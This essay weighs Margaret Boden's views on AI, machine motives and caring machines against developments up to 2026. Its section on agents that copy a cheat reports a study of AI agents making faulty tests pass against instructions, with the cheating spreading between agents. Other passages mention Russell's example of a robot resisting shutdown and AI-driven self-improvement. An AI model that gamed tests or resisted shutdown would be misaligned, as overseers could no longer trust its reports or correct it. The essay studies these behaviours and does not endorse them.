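Boden thought that a general intelligence would need something like emotions. She told Oxford University Press that emotions are partly feelings but also mechanisms that evolved to schedule the actions of creatures with many goals. Her best example was MINDER, a program that simulates a nursemaid looking after several babies. The nursemaid has to feed them, watch them and keep them from falling into ditches, but she has only two hands and can't be in two places at once. MINDER schedules her tasks according to how urgent they are and whether they can be dropped or resumed later. Boden regarded this as a model of part of what anxiety does.

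A person has far more goals than the nursemaid, and also has sight, language, memory and movement, all of which have to work together. Boden thought researchers would need a theory of how all these work together. According to Physics World, she also thought general AI would almost certainly have to combine several existing approaches, such as neural networks and logic-based programs, and probably some new ones.

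Developers have made considerable progress without such a theory. A single model can now read a report, interpret a chart, write a program and discuss a divorce. Most of this progress came from neural networks, but models also work with conventional software such as search engines and proof checkers, so her prediction about combining approaches was partly right.

The best evidence on how well models sustain work on a complicated task comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon on software tasks in January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. She had guessed that the longest horizon would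 reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate was very rough (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long.

METR added longer tasks and published new results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. A week of programming involves planning, testing, noticing mistakes and going back to unfinished work. This is some of the scheduling that interested Boden, though it is still a long way from looking after babies.

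### Ideas and hardware

Boden was partly right that progress in AI takes powerful ideas as well as powerful hardware. The transformer was one such idea, and others went into training methods that faster computers alone would not have supplied. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, describes two stages of training. A model first learns from text, and researchers can measure the result by how well the model compresses text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for successful attempts and teaches it to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

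But hardware mattered too. Boden herself told Bealing that the advances of the 2010s were "technical rather than theoretical", and that AI had only recently had enough computing power to exploit theoretical ideas from the 1980s. If so, the field had powerful ideas decades before it had the hardware to use them.

Her stronger claim, that human-level AI would need a complete theory of human psychology, has held up much less well. Transformers and reinforcement learning don't explain how people remember a face or choose between two duties. The remaining progress to AGI may still require such a theory, but Boden would have expected researchers to need much of it to get as far as they have.

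### Copying the brain

One way to avoid needing a theory would be whole-brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a brain in fine detail and reproduce its activity on a computer. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had claimed, much as Boden did, that people must understand the brain before they can match it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets us simulate systems we don't understand, and that brain scans were improving exponentially.

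Boden answered that a wiring map of a brain does not show what the brain is computing. Her example was *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Scientists mapped its whole nervous system almost forty years ago, but they still can't tell from the map how the worm decides what to do. The map shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another, whether it excites or inhibits it, or how the chemicals around them change their behaviour. *The Simulation That Failed*, an essay on uploading minds to computers, uses the same worm to argue that recreating human intelligence is "almost certainly impossible".

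That conclusion goes too far. The worm shows that a wiring map leaves out too much, but a scan that recorded everything important might work even if nobody understood the result. Nobody can record every molecule in a human brain, which has about 86 billion neurons, so researchers need some theory of how neurons compute to decide what to leave out. Boden was right that better scanners alone won't solve the problem.

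Cannon's general point has held up better than his example. Engineers have built very capable systems that they don't understand, by training networks on human writing instead of scanning brains. Boden's case against emulation doesn't rule this out.

### Money

Boden told Oxford University Press that human-level AI was "too difficult, and also too expensive". Her claim about expense is the clearest failure among her practical forecasts. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and several say openly that they are trying to build AGI or something beyond it. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public, an offering that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) called "blockbuster". Investors may still lose a great deal of money. *The AI payoff is real. The timeline is the problem* (Henriques, 2026) focused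 on how long they would have to wait for a return.

She probably went wrong because she pictured AGI as a huge scientific project that would be worth little until it was finished. But companies could sell each unfinished version and use the sales to attract money for the next.

### Where judgement still fails

The models are much weaker at tasks where nobody can quickly check how well they have done. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can do the checking. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was good.

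METR's November tests included work of this sort. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. The researchers gave agents open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

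A defender of Boden could say that this is the relevance problem again. An agent that writes a competent paper on a pointless question has misjudged what matters, much like the program that adds 30 and 20. I. J. Good's machine would also have to be better than people at judging what matters. But Boden thought that machines would fail at a child's joke, and they now fail at judgements that many people with doctorates also get wrong. After that much progress in ten years, machines may well get better at these judgements too.

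### Has self-improvement begun?

Boden's claim that superintelligence needs AGI first is true by definition, since a superintelligence is better than people at everything. But the claim is a weaker objection to Good's argument than it seems. Although Good's machine excels at everything, only its ability to design better machines drives the intelligence explosion. A system that was superb at AI research but poor at comforting a child could still start an explosion, and might acquire the missing abilities along the way.

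This possibility is no longer remote. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that AI systems have begun to automate more of their own development. Kaplan wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", using "recursive self-improvement" to mean a repeating cycle of AI improving AI. People at the leading companies now plan for something Boden called nonsense in 2016.

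In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Newsroom America reported that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. A constant doubling would fit a year's progress into six months, which is very fast but isn't an explosion. An explosion would require each generation of AI to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this is happening, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR added that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

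## Machine motives and the dangers she took seriously

Boden had another reason for not fearing a machine takeover. She thought machines would never want to take over, however clever they became. "They don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do," she told the British Academy Review in autumn 2018. She had made the argument at length that June in a public lecture at Cambridge, and Aeon magazine published an edited version as *Robot says* (2018).

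The essay opens with *The Beast in the Jungle*, a novella by Henry James. John Marcher believes something marks him out from everyone else, but he can't tell what it is. His companion May Bartram works it out but doesn't tell him. Marcher has been helpful and considerate to her for years, yet neither she nor anyone else has ever really mattered to him. Boden wrote that this sets Marcher apart from other people but not from AI systems, to which nothing matters.

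### Needs and metabolism

Her argument starts from needs. An animal needs food and warmth to survive, and its hormones and neurotransmitters drive it to look for them. People also need company and respect, which Boden placed above food and safety on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's ladder of needs. Things matter to a creature because they help or hinder it in meeting its needs. A computer has no needs, so nothing matters to it. A programmer can give it goals, but they "are empty of feeling", as she wrote in the essay, quoted in The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025).

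Boden admired MINDER, a simulated nursemaid, as a model of anxiety. But the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world* quotes her as writing that "this wasn't real anxiety: the computer couldn't care less". If a simulated baby falls into a simulated ditch, the program records a failure but feels no distress.

An obvious reply is that computers need electricity. Boden had dealt with something close to this twenty years earlier. Boden (1998), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, asked whether a creature that exists only inside a computer could be alive, and distinguished three senses of "metabolism":

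- Depending on energy to exist. The biologist Tom Ray's digital creatures, strings of code that copied themselves and competed for computer memory, pass this test because they would vanish if somebody pulled the plug.
- Having one's own supply of energy to spend on behaviour. Grey Walter's robot tortoises pass, since they broke off whatever they were doing to recharge their batteries.
- Using energy and matter to build and maintain one's own body. This takes a complicated chemistry for storing energy, releasing it and getting rid of waste, and no existing robot has one.

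Boden argued that biologists mean the third sense and that life requires it. She tested the idea on *Creatures*, a computer game whose players raised cuddly animals called norns. Each norn had simulated genes, a small neural network and a body chemistry with 255 virtual substances. Some players mourned when a norn died. But a norn contained no actual glucose, and Boden wrote that norns "don't enjoy their history, nor suffer it either".

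The paper gives good reasons for denying that a program is alive. But the 2018 argument also requires that only living things can care, and the paper contains no argument for that. A reader of the philosophy blog Conscious Entities argued that a robot vacuum cleaner looking for its charger is exactly analogous to a hungry person. The vacuum cleaner, like the tortoises, has a metabolism only in the second sense. Boden would say that this isn't enough for a real need, but someone who thinks hunger is a control system with a target will see no reason to agree.

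Her position is also hard to reconcile with her theory that the mind is a set of virtual machines. If caring requires a metabolism, at least one important part of the human mind can't run on a computer. Boden did allow that people might one day make living things from an unfamiliar biochemistry, and such a creature could have needs, though it wouldn't be a computer.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex, resolves the conflict by giving up the virtual machines. He thinks that consciousness probably depends on life. On his account, a brain's main function is to keep its body alive by constantly predicting and correcting variables like heart rate and blood oxygen. Emotions and moods are how we experience this regulation, as things going well or badly. The regulation extends to the metabolism of each cell, so Seth doubts that anyone can separate the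 brain's software from its hardware. For example, some neurons apparently fire to clear the waste products of their own metabolism, so a silicon replacement would need a metabolism too.

Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that most of his colleagues disagree. The psychiatrist David Silbersweig, who responded to Boden's essay for the Michael Dukakis Institute, might be one of them. He accepted her contrast between human drives and programmed goals but not her claim that machines can never have feelings. He suggested that if feelings arise from biological mechanisms that serve a particular function, a non-human system might have some version of them, although it isn't clear how anybody would check.

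### Harm without wanting

Whether machines can have feelings may not affect how dangerous they are. Peter Hankins, who writes Conscious Entities, replied to Boden in August 2018 that machines might do bad things without caring about anything. Learning systems were already known to meet their goals by cheating in ways their makers had never imagined. He wondered whether a self-driving car with the goal of avoiding collisions might force everyone else off the road. One of his readers recalled the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that asking whether machines can think is like asking whether submarines can swim, and added that a submarine can sink your boat whether or not we call what it does swimming.

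Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a more general point with the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so if it plans well enough, it could work out that it should stop people from doing that, even if it had no fear of death. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning one that helps achieve another goal, and it helps with nearly any goal.

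Even the people who most fear AI don't usually claim that it has desires. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. According to Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), they accept that AI has no wants but argue that we can reason about it as though it did. A chess player does much the same when she says her computer wants her queen.

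Boden knew this argument. In *AI: Its Nature and Future* she described the worry that a superintelligence might harm us through indifference, without malice. She told the British Academy Review that robots don't want anything, but immediately added that they might come up with solutions "which don't suit us". This concession makes their lack of desires much less reassuring. A machine without desires won't hate people or seek revenge on them, but most of the scenarios that worry Russell involve neither.

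In the journal *Artificial Life*, Inman Harvey (2024) defends a view very close to Boden's. He argues that although today's neural networks owe much to cybernetics, researchers still set out to build tools for people to use. Tools have no motivations, so he would blame any risk entirely on their human users, since "the robots could not care less". He may be right about blame, but a tool can do harm without motives, as when a lorry parked without its handbrake on rolls down a hill. People need to know how likely such harm is, whoever is to blame.

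### Agents that copy a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on unwelcome solutions. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and carry out a task by themselves. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One of the tests had the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by having its code recognise that test and return the wrong answer.

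Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared record of submitted code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated because one sentence in the team instructions said that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

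Catching the cheats did not stop others from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheat in each network, and over three rounds the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30%. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%.

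These agents broke an explicit rule that their users had given them. Boden's remark that machines "do what they are designed to do" fits a program like MINDER, whose programmers wrote its rules. It fits a trained model much less well, because nobody writes a rule for each thing the model does.

But nothing in the results suggests that the agents cared about passing. Vaid offers two explanations, neither of which requires the agents to feel anything. The agents may have taken the accepted label as permission, which would explain why they copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it as accepted. The record may also have shown them how to cheat, since it contained code that passed a test no honest solution could pass. The habit didn't last long, either. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against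 32%), but the difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Differences in training may explain why the two models behaved differently. A company choosing between them can rely on that difference without deciding whether either has feelings. It is unclear how far the results apply outside programming, and passing a faulty test is very different from taking over the world. All the tasks were of one kind, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

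### Work, weapons and the picture of people

The dangers Boden took seriously came mostly from what people would do with AI. She wrote a chapter about them, "Social Significance", in *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977), when few people outside the field had heard of AI. Among other things, she worried that users would treat a program's answers as objective, although every program depends on assumptions that somebody chose.

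Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had argued the year before that AI encourages people to think of themselves as mere machines. Boden thought it could do the opposite. Many readers had thought that behaviourism and biology left no room for beliefs or purposes. A program that plans or interprets a picture has to contain something like goals and beliefs, so AI showed that a science of the mind could take these seriously. She still held this view in 1990, in an essay on AI's social impact in a book by Kurzweil. Her argument is a good one against behaviourism, but Seth sees more danger now in the comparison itself, because people who confuse themselves with chatbots will overestimate chatbots and underestimate themselves.

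In the 1990 essay, Boden was also hopeful about work. She thought automation could free people from drudgery, and that more of them might then work in teaching, crafts and the caring professions. By 2016 her list of dangers included unemployment, the use of machines in those same caring jobs, threats to privacy, autonomous weapons, and systems that optimise some measure without accounting for what matters to people.

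She was gloomier still in her British Academy Review interview. She said that new jobs such as data scientist were appearing, but that machines could already search for legal precedents better than many young lawyers. She doubted that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of means, would solve the problem. She asked where the money would come from if a few companies held most of the wealth and avoided tax, and how people would lead satisfying lives without work. She thought there could be "very nasty social disruption". On weapons, she allowed that large states might be as restrained as the United States and the Soviet Union had been with nuclear arms, but she didn't expect the same of every country or group that might get hold of them.

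Velcro City's *Cold equations in the care vacuum*, a blog post about her essay, adds to the last item on the 2016 list by arguing that, because algorithms care about nothing, their designers' unexamined priorities fill the gap. Its example is Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which the post calls horrifically dehumanising even though hardly any of it was automated at the time. That suggests organisations don't need AI to ignore what matters to people.

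### Carers and companions

Boden objected to artificial carers because she thought that caring for someone, in the full sense, means that the person matters to you. Nobody matters to a computer, so it can only imitate sympathy. People need respect from others as well as comfort, and an imitation can't provide that respect. In a passage that Velcro City quotes, she concluded that relying too much on such machines would be "a betrayal of the user's human dignity". She cited Weizenbaum, who in 1976 had called it "simply obscene" to substitute a computer for a person in a job that involves respect, understanding and love.

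On this view it makes no difference whether the user is pleased. May Bartram had years of attentive company from Marcher, and readers still feel that he wronged her. A critic could answer that many human carers are bored or indifferent, and that a lonely person may have no one else to talk to. Boden's argument is stronger against replacing a nurse than against giving a chatbot to someone who would otherwise spend the evening alone, and she herself complained about *over*-reliance.

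Many users report benefits. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found in experiments published in 2025 that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, largely because users felt heard, though Boden would say that nobody had heard them. But in a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that those who used a chatbot most each day were lonelier and spent less time with other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

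In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that its chatbots had presented themselves to him as a real person, a therapist and a lover. Other families brought similar suits. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle with Garcia and several others, so no jury decided whether it was responsible.

A friend who cared about the boy would probably have told somebody. But developers can build a program that raises an alarm even though it doesn't care. Boden's objection is harder to answer because it would apply equally to a perfectly safe companion.

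### Rules for robots

In 2010 two British research councils brought together a group of experts, Boden among them, to draft rules for robotics. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had addressed his famous three laws to robots. The group addressed its five principles to the people who design, sell and use them:

1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
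2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it plain that a robot is a machine.
5. It should always be clear who is legally responsible for a robot.

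The second principle fits Boden's view that machines have no motives of their own. The fifth requires that it be clear who is responsible for a robot, which she still thought unsettled in 2018. She told the British Academy Review that year that the courts would have to decide whether the manufacturer, the programmer, the retailer or the user was responsible for a death caused by a driverless car. The exception in the first principle exempts the military uses that worried her.

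The fourth principle applies most directly to companions, but it may not be enough to protect their users. Seth compares the impression that a chatbot is conscious to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even after one has measured them. If he is right, a user can know that a companion is a machine and still feel that it cares.

Boden considered the singularity an illusion, but she thought the fear of it had done some good by making people in and outside the field pay attention to nearer dangers that she had been writing about since 1977. Her lecture, essay and interview of 2018 came four years before ChatGPT. At the end of the interview she said she had four grandchildren and didn't envy any of them, because AI and global warming would give them a very hard life.
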